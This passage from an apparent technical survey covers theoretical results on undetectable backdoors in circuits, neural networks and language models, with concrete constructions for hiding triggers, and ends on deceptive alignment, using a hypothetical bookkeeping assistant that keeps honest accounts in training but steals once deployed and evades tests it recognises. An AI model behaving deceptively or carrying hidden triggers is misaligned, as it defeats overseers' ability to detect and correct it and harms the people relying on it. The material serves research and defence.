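Defence by retraining needs an efficient learner. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that a polynomial-time learner for formulas could be used to break the RSA function and to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Their result covers learners that output any efficiently computable model, so training a neural network instead of a formula would not help.

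A version of the argument uses cube roots modulo a number N. For N = 33, someone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can work out that raising a number to the power 7 undoes cubing, and so can easily recover 2 from its cube, 8. Cryptographers believe that finding cube roots is hard when N is very large and its factors are unknown.

Suppose a learner receives examples that pair a number with one bit of its cube root. It could have produced these examples itself by choosing random numbers and cubing them. If it could learn to predict each bit of the cube root for new numbers, it could compute cube roots without knowing the factors.

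A shallow circuit must be able to compute the function being learned, but raising y to a secret power by repeated squaring takes too many sequential steps. The examples therefore include y, y², y⁴ and so on as part of the input. For y = 8, the list modulo 33 is 8, 31, 4, 16, 25. If the secret power is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, the circuit multiplies the first three numbers and gets 992, which is 2 modulo 33. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover showed in 1986 that circuits of logarithmic depth can multiply many numbers in this way.

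For decision trees, the defender could learn efficiently by choosing its own inputs and running the suspect tree on them. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov) showed that formulas remain hard to learn even when the learner can do this, under the same kinds of assumption. *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (Kharitonov) extended this result to uniformly random inputs, and to learners that only have to be right slightly more than half the time.

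None of these results shows that defence is impossible, because they concern learners that see only a function's outputs, whereas the defender sees the formula. The most direct circuit for cube roots exposes the secret exponent to the defender. An attacker would have to hide it, so the question is again whether such a circuit can be obfuscated.

### What the obfuscation attack would need

The attack on general circuits works for any class that contains the obfuscated programs the attack uses. For Boolean formulas and shallow circuits, those programs must have logarithmic depth, so both the pseudorandom function and the obfuscator's output must be computable in that depth.

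The tree construction of pseudorandom functions is too deep, because it applies a generator n times in sequence. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found a shallower function in 1997. Its key is a list of secret numbers, one for each input bit. The function multiplies together the secret numbers that correspond to input bits equal to 1, then raises a fixed number g to that product. The circuit can store g, g², g⁴ and so on, so the calculation consists of two multiplications of many numbers, as in the cube-root example.

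The attack's proof also requires a puncturable key. *Bootstrapping Obfuscators via Fast Pseudorandom Functions* (Applebaum, 2013) extends obfuscation from shallow circuits to all circuits using only an ordinary shallow pseudorandom function, because it starts from virtual black-box obfuscators. Canetti, Lin and colleagues proved a similar result for iO in *Obfuscation of Probabilistic Circuits and Applications*, but their proof needs a puncturable pseudorandom function computable in logarithmic depth, whose existence they assume. Constructions from LWE are natural candidates, since much of their computation is parallel. One-way functions alone are not known to be enough, so an impossibility theorem for formulas would probably need a stronger assumption than the theorem for circuits.

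The depth of the obfuscated program is a bigger obstacle. Many obfuscators read an n-bit input one bit at a time, which takes at least n sequential steps. Applebaum and Brakerski, in *Obfuscating Circuits via Composite-Order Graded Encoding*, describe a more direct design that works on shallow circuits gate by gate. For a function with an m-bit description, the obfuscated program consists of 4n + 2m + 2 encoded numbers. Running it takes a number of operations proportional to the size of the original circuit.

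But each operation handles long encoded numbers, and multiplying two of them takes about log n levels of ordinary gates. If the original circuit has about log n levels, the obfuscated program has about (log n)² levels when run in the obvious way. That is too many, since (log n)² eventually exceeds c·log n for every constant c. There may be a way to run it with fewer levels, as there was for multiplying many numbers. The security proof also assumes an idealised multilinear map, and there are serious attacks on the available maps.

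The attacker chooses the input distribution, so it might try to reduce circuit depth by including the values of the program's gates in each input, like the powers of y in the cube-root example. Unlike those powers, which do not depend on the secret exponent, the gate values depend on the program. The attacker must fix the distribution before it learns the trigger, so the values attached to the trigger would be those of the original program, and the defender could read the correct output from them.

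Nobody seems to have shown whether an obfuscator can produce programs that run in logarithmic depth. This matters for Question 7.1 because if such an obfuscator and a shallow puncturable pseudorandom function both exist, formulas are not efficiently defendable. So if the pseudorandom function exists, an efficient defence for formulas would prove that no secure obfuscator for shallow circuits can have shallow output. A fully general defence is therefore harder to find than the simplicity of formulas might suggest.

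Using a private puncturable pseudorandom function, as ARC suggests, would avoid the need for an obfuscator. If the sketch given earlier for general circuits can be completed, it would also work for formulas, as long as a circuit of logarithmic depth can evaluate the function from its punctured key. The lattice-based constructions, which began with *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions*, keep the punctured point encrypted even while comparing the input with it. The comparison takes about log n rounds of multiplication, each about log n levels deep, so the direct method again has depth of about (log n)². If the sketch can be completed, an evaluation method of logarithmic depth would limit every efficient defender of formulas to winning about three quarters of the time.

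### Read's example

A defender could instead look for a test similar to the leaf-depth test for trees, hoping that a trigger produces an unlikely pattern of inputs at some gate of a formula.

This test would rarely flag honest inputs. Each two-input gate has four possible input patterns. If a formula has 1,000 gates and the defender rejects whenever some gate receives a pattern whose probability at that gate is below 2.5 in a million, a random input causes a false alarm at most 1% of the time. But the test can miss triggers, as Thomas Read showed with an example included in Christiano and colleagues' paper.

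With four input bits, the original function is f = x₄x₃, and the backdoored function is

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means OR. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂. Multiplying the rest by x₃ gives

f* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The middle term disappears because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is. The two functions therefore differ only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1 and x₄ is 0, which makes (1,1,1,0) the trigger. Here is what each gate of f* receives on it:

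| Gate | Inputs on the trigger | Number of the 16 possible inputs that give the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| p = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| q = x₁ OR p | 1, 0 | 6 |
| r = q AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 |
| s = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| t = r OR s | 1, 0 | 4 |
| output = t AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 |

The trigger is one of 16 inputs, but every pattern it produces at a gate occurs on at least a quarter of inputs. Read's construction extends to any number of bits, with (1,…,1,0) as the trigger. At n = 100, the trigger has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but every gate still receives each of its four input patterns with probability at least 1/8.

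The formula passes a value along a chain. When the input's last bit is 1, this value copies the most recent bit, so it is often 1. When the last bit is 0, the value stays 1 only if every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger, the value stays 1 along the whole chain for this second reason, which is very rare, but no single gate receives enough information to tell the two reasons apart.

A defender who examined neighbouring gates together would catch this trigger, because in the four-bit formula r = 1, s = 0 and x₃ = 1 occur together only on (1,1,1,0). But an attacker who knew how many gates the defender examined together might be able to spread the combination over more gates.

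Read's example is also not a general attack on formulas. The original function depends on only two bits, so a defender who knew this could learn the function from examples and notice the wrong answer.

### Rewriting the formula

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might first rewrite the formula. The expanded form of Read's formula contains the AND of the first n − 1 bits, which equals 1 on the trigger but on only a fraction 2^(−(n−1)) of all inputs. At n = 100, a test for rare patterns would flag this part.

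Rewriting does not spoil the guarantee against false alarms, as long as the defender rewrites the formula without using the given input and the result stays reasonably small. But multiplying out brackets can make a formula enormous. For example, the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₃ ∨ x₄)…(x₉₉ ∨ x₁₀₀)

has 50 brackets, and expanding it gives 2⁵⁰ terms, more than 10¹⁵.

The defender might look for a better rewriting method that turns all equivalent formulas into the same standard form. No such method can run in polynomial time unless P = NP, because comparing a formula's standard form with that of a formula that always outputs 0 would decide whether the first formula ever outputs 1, which is an NP-hard problem.

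A defence only has to rewrite a formula in a way that exposes most triggers, which is a weaker requirement than putting it in a standard form. Nobody has described an efficient method that does this for all formulas, and none exists if formulas can contain obfuscated programs of the kind described above.

### Later work on mechanisms

ARC's more recent theoretical work is on the related problem of explaining a network's behaviour from its structure. In his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes ARC's work on estimating the average output of circuits and neural networks from their internal structure. These estimates are meant to compete with those from random samples.

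Better probability estimates could help a defender who looks for rare patterns. Testing a million random inputs cannot show whether an event has probability 2⁻³⁰ or 2⁻⁹⁹, because the event will probably never occur among them. A calculation from the formula itself might, but it would have to account for variables that appear more than once. In the four-bit version of Read's formula, treating the two inputs of each gate as independent gives an estimate that f* outputs 1 on 24% of inputs, when the correct figure is 31%. Better estimates alone would not reveal Read's trigger, because the probabilities at the individual gates are ordinary. The defender also has to know which combination of gates to examine.

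Aaronson also discusses Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns neural networks that take 2n bits and produce n real numbers. If such a network has random weights and its outputs behave like independent coin tosses, all n outputs are negative on about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs. A network with no such input would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence, unless something in its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that every network without such an input has a short piece of evidence that lets an efficient checker distinguish it from a random network with, say, 99% confidence. He first stated the problem for random reversible circuits.

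Aaronson is sceptical because he thinks the reason a network has this unusual property may by default be inscrutable and obfuscated. He and John Dunbar have worked out which activation functions make very wide random networks random enough for the question to make sense, but they have not answered it.

Even if true, the conjecture would not settle Question 7.1. Under the conjecture, evidence exists, but there may be no efficient way to find it, and a defender of formulas has to decide in polynomial time. The conjecture also concerns a property that holds on every input, whereas a backdoor may change the answer on only one input.

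## Neural networks: undetectable backdoors with and without obfuscation

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir were the first to prove that a neural network can hide a backdoor. Their result is about static detection, not the runtime detection covered by the circuit theorem.

Their backdoor also does more than the one in the circuit theorem, which changes only the answer on one random trigger. Snoogle can use a secret key to slightly alter any application so that the network gives the answer the customer paid for.

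### Signatures and random features

One construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can attach a short string, the signature, to any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Snoogle's network runs a signature check alongside the honest classifier. If the least important digits of an application contain a valid signature on the rest, the network gives the planted answer, and otherwise it gives the honest one. An examiner who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which its answer differs from the honest classifier's. This works for any honest classifier, but an examiner who can read the weights will find the signature check.

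To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, the 2022 paper uses a simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. The model multiplies the input x by a random matrix G, adds random offsets b, and takes the cosine of each result. Training sets only the weights w of the final sum:

h(x) = sign( Σⱼ wⱼ·cos(2π(Gⱼ·x + bⱼ)) ),

where Gⱼ is row j of G. Nobody trains G, so the examiner knows exactly how it should look: its entries should be independent Gaussian numbers.

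The supplier draws G from a different distribution, under which adding the key to x shifts every Gⱼ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. If Gⱼ·x + bⱼ is 0.1 and the key adds 3.5, the cosine changes from cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Nearly every feature changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the decision reverses.

To notice the change in G, the examiner would have to solve continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a version of LWE that uses real numbers. The examiner must distinguish a round cloud of Gaussian points from one whose points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to a secret direction. As Collins, Cumberland and colleagues recount in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), an efficient algorithm for CLWE would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The guarantee holds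 even if the examiner sees all the weights and the training data.

This backdoor has two weaknesses. First, a customer who has an application from before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on every other application. Second, the key gives its owner little power, because an outsider can efficiently find more effective alterations without it, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing. Honest models of this type are therefore just as easy to fool.

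Collins and colleagues built the construction with two standard Python libraries, showing that it is easy to build and needs no specialised cryptographic software. They compared the matrices and outputs of clean and backdoored models for keys of varying sparsity and found no evidence of a difference. This adds little to the case for undetectability, because they ran only a handful of tests and the theorem already covers every efficient test. They also drew G by default from an approximation to the distribution in the theorem, although they derived an exact method as well.

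### Obfuscating a whole network

The 2022 paper left open whether a supplier could hide a backdoor in any kind of network from someone who can read its weights. This is unlikely to be possible for every training method. For example, if training involves no randomness, an examiner who knows the data can repeat the training and compare the result with the supplied network.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, avoid this problem by adding obfuscation to the honest procedure. The honest supplier trains a network by any method, then obfuscates it before delivering it. If one-way functions and iO exist, a dishonest supplier can then deliver a backdoored network that no efficient examiner can distinguish from the honest one, even with all the weights.

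Since iO applies to circuits, the supplier has to convert the network to a circuit and back:

training → network → circuit → obfuscated circuit → network.

Suppose the inputs and the output are numbers between 0 and 1. The conversion keeps the first k binary digits of each input. With k = 4, the number 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, becomes the four bits 1011. A circuit then carries out the network's arithmetic on these bits, and its output bits again represent a number. The supplier converts the obfuscated circuit back by building a network that imitates the circuit's gates.

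Each conversion introduces a small error. Suppose the original network is L-Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. The circuit's output is then within L/2ᵏ of the network's, and the conversion back adds an error of at most 6L/2ᵏ. For L = 10 and k = 20, the total error is below 0.00007. Both conversions run in polynomial time.

The dishonest supplier follows the same procedure but modifies the circuit before obfuscating it. The modified circuit applies a hidden test to the low-order digits of the input. If they pass, the circuit outputs a value the supplier chose in advance. Otherwise, it outputs what the original circuit would have.

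The test uses the earlier trick for hiding a trigger from a static examiner. It applies a pseudorandom generator to some of the low-order digits and compares the result with a stored string, the generator's output on a secret seed. The supplier can pass the test by writing the seed into those digits. Once the circuit is obfuscated, an efficient examiner cannot distinguish it from one that no input can trigger.

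Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a hard logic puzzle would not work in place of the generator. The honest circuit would contain a puzzle with no solution and the backdoored circuit one with a solution, and the examiner would have to be unable to tell them apart. The usual hardness assumption doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that no efficient algorithm solves every puzzle. For any particular puzzle, there is a trivial algorithm that has the solution built in and checks it. The supplier needs puzzles that are hard on average, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

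If this were the only test, any customer who saw one altered application could copy its seed into others. The backdoor therefore also requires a valid signature on the high-order digits. A signature for one application doesn't work for another, and the circuit contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Even a customer who has bought many altered applications cannot efficiently make a new one, except by finding an input that would fool the network without the backdoor.

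This theorem covers networks that people might want to use, unlike the circuit theorem, which starts from functions with pseudorandom outputs. The honest classifier can be as simple and accurate as the bank likes, because the static examiner never receives an altered application and so can't question the classifier's answer to one.

In 2021 Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon used similar tools for a different purpose: to design a model that fits its training data perfectly and is wrong on everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. A few fresh, correctly labelled examples would expose such a model, but not the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, because the backdoored network gives the same answer as an honestly trained network on nearly every input.

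### Language models

Text has no low-order digits to alter, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt, and an inverse that extracts it. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It extracts a string from every prompt, applies the generator test to it, and uses the malicious model if the string is the secret seed.

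A language model has a finite vocabulary, so converting it to a circuit doesn't require rounding its inputs. Given iO, one-way functions and the steganographic function, no efficient examiner with full access to the weights can tell the backdoored model from an honestly obfuscated one. This result is also static, and it lacks the protection against copying because it is unclear which part of a prompt should carry the signature and which the message.

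The assumption about steganography is easy to satisfy as stated, because it requires only that the hidden string can be recovered. A function that overwrites part of the prompt with the secret bits would qualify, even if the change were easy to notice. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of spelling mistakes, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need about 64 misspellings, which would be hard to overlook.

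### What counts as an honest network

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* objects that even the honest networks in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that expects an ordinary trained network would notice at once if it received an obfuscated one, with or without a backdoor. The theorem shows only that the bank could not tell whether the obfuscated network had a backdoor.

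Kalavasis and colleagues answer that honest suppliers have reasons to obfuscate. A network's weights can reveal how it works, or even some of its training data, and software companies already distribute machine code instead of readable source code. But iO may still let a network reveal more than its outputs do, and the researchers acknowledge that no obfuscator stops privacy attacks that use only the outputs.

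The honest procedure also requires far too much computation at present, since the best implementation of iO has difficulty with four-bit circuits. The theorem is better read as a warning about a possible future practice than as a description of networks now in use. This attack can't be used if a buyer insists on a network that comes straight from training.

Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether something weaker than iO would be enough. Several papers from 2026 do not use iO, but each needs its own assumption about what an honest network looks like.

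### Collisions in a random first layer

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, concerns networks that compress their input with a random matrix. The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
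- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, so they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in an image.

Random compression is a standard technique because it roughly preserves distances between typical inputs, but it cannot preserve all distances. For a typical matrix A, some of the 2ⁿ vectors z with entries ±1 make every entry of Az as small as about √n·2^(−n/m). Adding such a z to an input x barely changes the first layer's output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z.

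Such vectors exist in honest networks too, but finding one from the matrix would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The supplier avoids this search by choosing z first and then drawing a random matrix that maps z close to zero.

This backdoor lets the supplier change an input while keeping the output almost the same, whereas Snoogle makes a small change to an application to get a different answer. It could cause false matches in a system that compares images, but it doesn't let the supplier choose the network's answer.

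Because the supplier chooses z first, its method slightly favours matrices that have many suitable vectors z. Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely in honest training, one with 90 suitable vectors and the other with 110. The supplier would produce the first 45% of the time and the second 55% of the time. The main part of the proof shows that, when m is large but much smaller than n, the number of suitable vectors varies so little between matrices that this bias nearly disappears.

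Even an examiner with unlimited time can therefore distinguish the honest and backdoored networks with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only for the claim that outsiders cannot find similar pairs of inputs. An examiner with unlimited time could find a suitable z by trying every possible value, but would find one in an honest network too.

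An efficient test, which sums the squares of the matrix's entries, comes close to this limit. The supplier's matrix has almost no component in the direction of z, so the sum is slightly too small. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum averages a million in an honest matrix and about 100 less in a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400. An examiner who relied on this test would guess correctly about 51.4% of the time, an advantage that is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

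Bogdanov and colleagues measure the supplier's power by a ratio they call backdoor strength. It compares the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve with the largest one that the supplier's pairs produce. The theorem puts it at roughly

2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β),

where β is the most by which the later layers can distort relative distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷ divided by β. The distortion can be large. For a common activation function, the leaky rectifier with slope 0.01, five layers can already contribute a factor of 10¹⁰, which leaves a strength of around 10¹⁷.

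In a demonstration, they trained a network on 28 × 28 images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The network produced a list of numbers for each image rather than a class label, because a final layer with only ten outputs would compress its input and violate the second condition. A simple classifier that used these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Its accuracy fell to 86.5% after they made the images greyer to leave room for the changes to the pixels. With the backdoor, they could make two visibly different images produce far more similar lists than two images of the same type of clothing normally would.

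However, the theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. Its first layer has n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a strength below 1. The supplier can strengthen the backdoor by making the matrix cancel z more closely than the theorem allows, but an examiner with unlimited time could then detect it.

Their tests of single-layer networks also go beyond the theorem. For matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, they compared the length of Az for the planted z with the shortest length found by three search algorithms. The planted z gave a length about 200 million to 400 million times smaller. They suggest such backdoors may still be hidden from efficient examiners, but have not proved it.

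The same construction could help a supplier prove that it trained a model. The supplier would reveal z, and anyone could check with two queries that the model's outputs for 0 and z are almost the same. Nobody else could efficiently produce such a vector.

### Sparse secrets and learned directions

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend such guarantees to ordinary image classifiers. Both start from another construction in the 2022 paper, for networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained units. The security of that construction depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

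Suppose an examiner receives many lists of 10,000 numbers. In the honest case, the numbers are independent Gaussians. In the other case, a secret set of 100 positions also shares a weak common signal. With unlimited time, the examiner could test every set of 100 positions, but researchers believe no efficient method works when the signal is weak enough. Their main evidence comes from planted clique, the well-studied problem of finding a small group of mutually connected points in a random network. Under this assumption, an efficient examiner's advantage over guessing tends to zero, but it need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

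*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, uses this idea to plant a backdoor in a classifier that someone else has already trained. The attack adds a sparse signal to some of the weights in the network's final, fully connected layers, along with Gaussian noise to hide it. A small fixed change to an image then pushes the classifier towards a target answer.

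A trained classifier has one particular set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of honest weights to compare the backdoored ones with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with the original network plus the same kind of noise. If the original classifier separates its answers by a wide enough margin, the noise doesn't change any of them, so they count the noisy version as clean. Distinguishing it from the backdoored version is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for an examiner who sees all the weights.

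Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the changed images got the attacker's answer 99.5% of the time with a plain convolutional network, 93.5% with a ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a vision transformer. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in only some cases. They conclude that defenders should concentrate on methods that neutralise backdoors without finding them.

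In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noisy reference network. This resembles the objection to obfuscated networks. An examiner who notices the added noise, or has a copy of the original weights, knows that someone has changed the network but can't tell whether the change is harmful. The attack's proof also relies on the ReLU activation function, which many modern networks no longer use.

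Eggen and colleagues instead use the directions that a trained classifier must already contain in its internal representation to separate one class from another. Their method finds such a direction for a chosen pair of classes and strengthens the final layer's response along a sparse version of it. A small change to an image of one class can then make the network assign it to the other. The honest reference is an ordinary trained network, which avoids the objection they raise against Choudhary and colleagues.

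With this more natural reference, Eggen and colleagues can only conjecture that detection is intractable, because nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. The hardness of sparse PCA doesn't prove the conjecture, because it concerns a random secret direction and their direction comes from the data. An examiner could compute the same directions for every pair of classes, but would still need to know how strongly an honest network responds to each.

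They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They also tried five defences, including pruning, adding noise to the weights and searching for the trigger. None removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. This is useful evidence about existing defences, but it cannot rule out better ones.

### Backdoors that a network learns from examples

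In all these constructions, the supplier writes some of the weights or controls the randomness of training. Kaneko's argument about poisoned data, by contrast, covers attackers who can influence the network only through the labels on its training examples.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker, drawn from the same distribution, can run the attacker's training procedure and see which inputs make the resulting network misbehave. This gives the defender a copy of the rule for recognising triggers, with the same error guarantees as the attacker's network. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn this way, the attacker cannot install it through poisoning.

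A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input or the system prompt, the defender can read it. Otherwise it can influence the network only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key was completely random, learning the rule amounted to solving a close relative of LWE, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

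The theorem requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested, so it does not cover an attacker who designs training inputs around the secret. The defender also needs known triggers, which might come from logs of earlier attacks.

### When the trigger arrives

The undetectability guarantees described above for networks are all static. The circuit theorem is the only impossibility result in the table that covers a defender who also receives the trigger.

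| Result | Question | Defender's access | Honest model | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | static | outputs only | any network | one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | static | all weights | random features, trained output weights | hardness of CLWE |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | static | all weights | any trained network, then obfuscated | iO and one-way functions |
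| Bogdanov and colleagues | static | all weights, unlimited time | random compressing first layer | proved without assumptions |
| Choudhary and colleagues | static | all weights | trained network plus noise | hardness of sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | static | all weights | ordinary trained network | conjecture |
| Circuit theorem | runtime | whole circuit and the input | obfuscated pseudorandom function | iO and one-way functions |

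A static guarantee can fail once the defender sees an altered input. In the attack of Kalavasis and colleagues, the seed and the signature sit in the low-order digits. Suppose the honest network has L = 10 and the attack uses only digits after the sixteenth. Changing those digits can move the honest output by at most about 0.00015, plus rounding. If an altered application scores 0.9, and the score falls to 0.2 when the defender scrambles those digits, the defender has found the trigger and probably the correct score. The same test detects the signature backdoor from 2022, even if the defender can only run the network. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that noise defeats their attack, but expect that modified attacks could get round it.

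Random Fourier features are harder to protect in this way. Adding the key reverses the decision at almost every point, so the decisions for the altered application's neighbours are reversed too, and adding a little noise doesn't expose the change. Much wider noise doesn't help either, because it would make the average answers around the original and altered applications nearly equal. Since those averages are also opposites, both must be close to zero. However, no proof shows that runtime detection is impossible here, and someone who sees both versions of one application can calculate the key.

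A defender that receives both inputs of a collision from Bogdanov and colleagues' construction can check whether two clearly different images have produced almost identical outputs. The difference between the images then reveals a multiple of z. Their theorem does not cover whether a defender could recognise one altered image on its own.

Kaneko's result helps the runtime defender, who can use a copy of the attacker's rule to screen each new input. But it requires known triggers, and the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game doesn't know any.

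The circuit theorem does extend to networks. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On inputs that are 0 or 1, such units can reproduce any circuit exactly:

NOT a = 1 − a,  a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1),

and OR can be built from these two. An efficient strategy that defended all polynomial-size networks would therefore defend all polynomial-size circuits as well, since the defender could convert the circuit to a network first. If iO and one-way functions exist, no such strategy is possible.

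This argument uses obfuscated pseudorandom functions rewritten as neural networks, which are even further from ordinary trained networks than those of Kalavasis and colleagues. The argument shows that no efficient runtime defence works for every polynomial-size network. Whether one could work for every network that ordinary training produces remains open.

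## Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they worried that a model might also hide bad behaviour when no one has tampered with it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility deceptive alignment in 2019, and it is also called scheming. A deceptively aligned model cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training, so training does not penalise it.

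In a 2024 talk, Hilton of ARC explained that current training methods improve average performance on the training inputs well but give no real guarantees about the worst case or unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping assistant on simulated company accounts. An honest assistant always keeps the accounts correctly, while a deceptive one does so in every simulation but diverts money once it concludes that the accounts are real. Because both give the same outputs throughout training, training based on those outputs cannot favour either one.

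The backdoor game matches this situation part by part:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution D | training distribution | the developer chooses it, not an attacker |
| Original function f | fully cooperative model | may never have existed |
| Backdoored function f* | deceptive model | comes from ordinary training |
| Trigger x* | input on which the model defects | not random |

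Runtime detection fits the analogy because, as Christiano and colleagues note, the developer moves last and can still modify the model after training or run a monitor beside it.

### Where the analogy breaks

In the game, the backdoor has to work for a trigger drawn at random from D. Christiano and colleagues identify this as the flaw in the analogy. The bookkeeping assistant defects on accounts it classifies as real, so its trigger is not random. There is also no attacker to insert the behaviour, so it has to arise from the model's architecture and training data.

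ARC treats the training process as an adversary. It acknowledges that an adversary with no constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The real difference between a cooperative and a deceptive model is in their internal reasoning, which is hard to formalise, so the game uses the random trigger as a simple substitute.

The substitute also hides a change of distribution, because ε measures how often the two models disagree on training inputs, and real inputs may differ. The assistant could differ from an honest one on only one in a trillion simulated accounts and still steal from one in ten real clients. A monitor could flag every input that looks unlike training, but that might include most real accounts, even those that the assistant handles honestly.

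Defection may be easier to find in a model with a long-term goal than in the circuit from the impossibility proof, because the model would defect in many different situations, whereas the circuit has a single trigger. If a model defects on one test in a million, five million independent tests will expose it with a probability of over 99%. This assumes that the model cannot recognise the tests. If it can, it may pass all of them however often it defects elsewhere.

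### Why retraining may not transfer

The theorem for defenders with unlimited time seems encouraging at first, because any deceptive behaviour that survives training should be rare enough for the defence to work. ARC argues that if the cooperative and deceptive models disagreed too often, ordinary training would encounter the disagreements and remove the deceptive behaviour.

Suppose a model has a VC dimension of a billion and trains on 20 billion examples. If the two versions disagree on one training input in 100 million, the training data will contain about 200 disagreements, which training can correct. If they disagree on one in a trillion, the data will probably contain none, and a defender with unlimited time would lose the backdoor game at most 1.5% of the time. The argument is only approximate. At one disagreement in 100 billion, the data would still probably contain none, but the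 bound on how often the defender loses rises to 15%.

However, ARC doubts that the defence itself, which retrains copies of the model and lets them vote, would work against deception. In the game, a small training sample probably misses the random trigger, so the copies learn the original function. In the bookkeeping case, all the examples are honest whether or not the model that produced them is deceptive, so training on them could produce either kind of model. If training tends to produce deceptive models, most copies will also divert the money when they handle real accounts, and their vote will agree with the suspect model.

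Other methods that pull a model towards something simpler or more typical have the same difficulty. ARC worries that these methods may favour deception, because reasoning about how to reach a goal is a general strategy that works in many situations. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in sampling a function close to the suspect one, although similar doubts apply.

They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which examine how the model computes its answer. A defender might find the part of the model that detects whether it is in training, and notice when that part behaves unusually. This would be similar to the leaf-depth test for decision trees, which flags inputs that take a rare path.

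A deceptive model may not need any unusual mechanism to defect. It could use the same calculation in training and afterwards to find the action that best serves its long-term goal. In training that action is to keep honest accounts, and later it is to steal. Only the result of the calculation changes, so the defender would need a way to recognise that change.

### What looser obfuscation would have to mean

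Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the proof's obfuscated pseudorandom function. But ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, because most networks remain largely opaque.

This step needs more support because the theorem is about what efficient algorithms can detect, not what people can understand. A comparable claim about trained networks would be that no test a developer could practically run can distinguish a cooperative model on ordinary inputs from a deceptive model on the inputs that make it defect.

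A network can be unreadable without meeting this condition. No one could understand a decision tree with a million leaves by reading it, but the leaf-depth test can still detect a backdoor in it. An examiner can also understand a model and still be unable to detect a backdoor, as in the random-features networks of the previous section, where the examiner knows what every weight is for but cannot tell whether the random matrix contains a hidden key.

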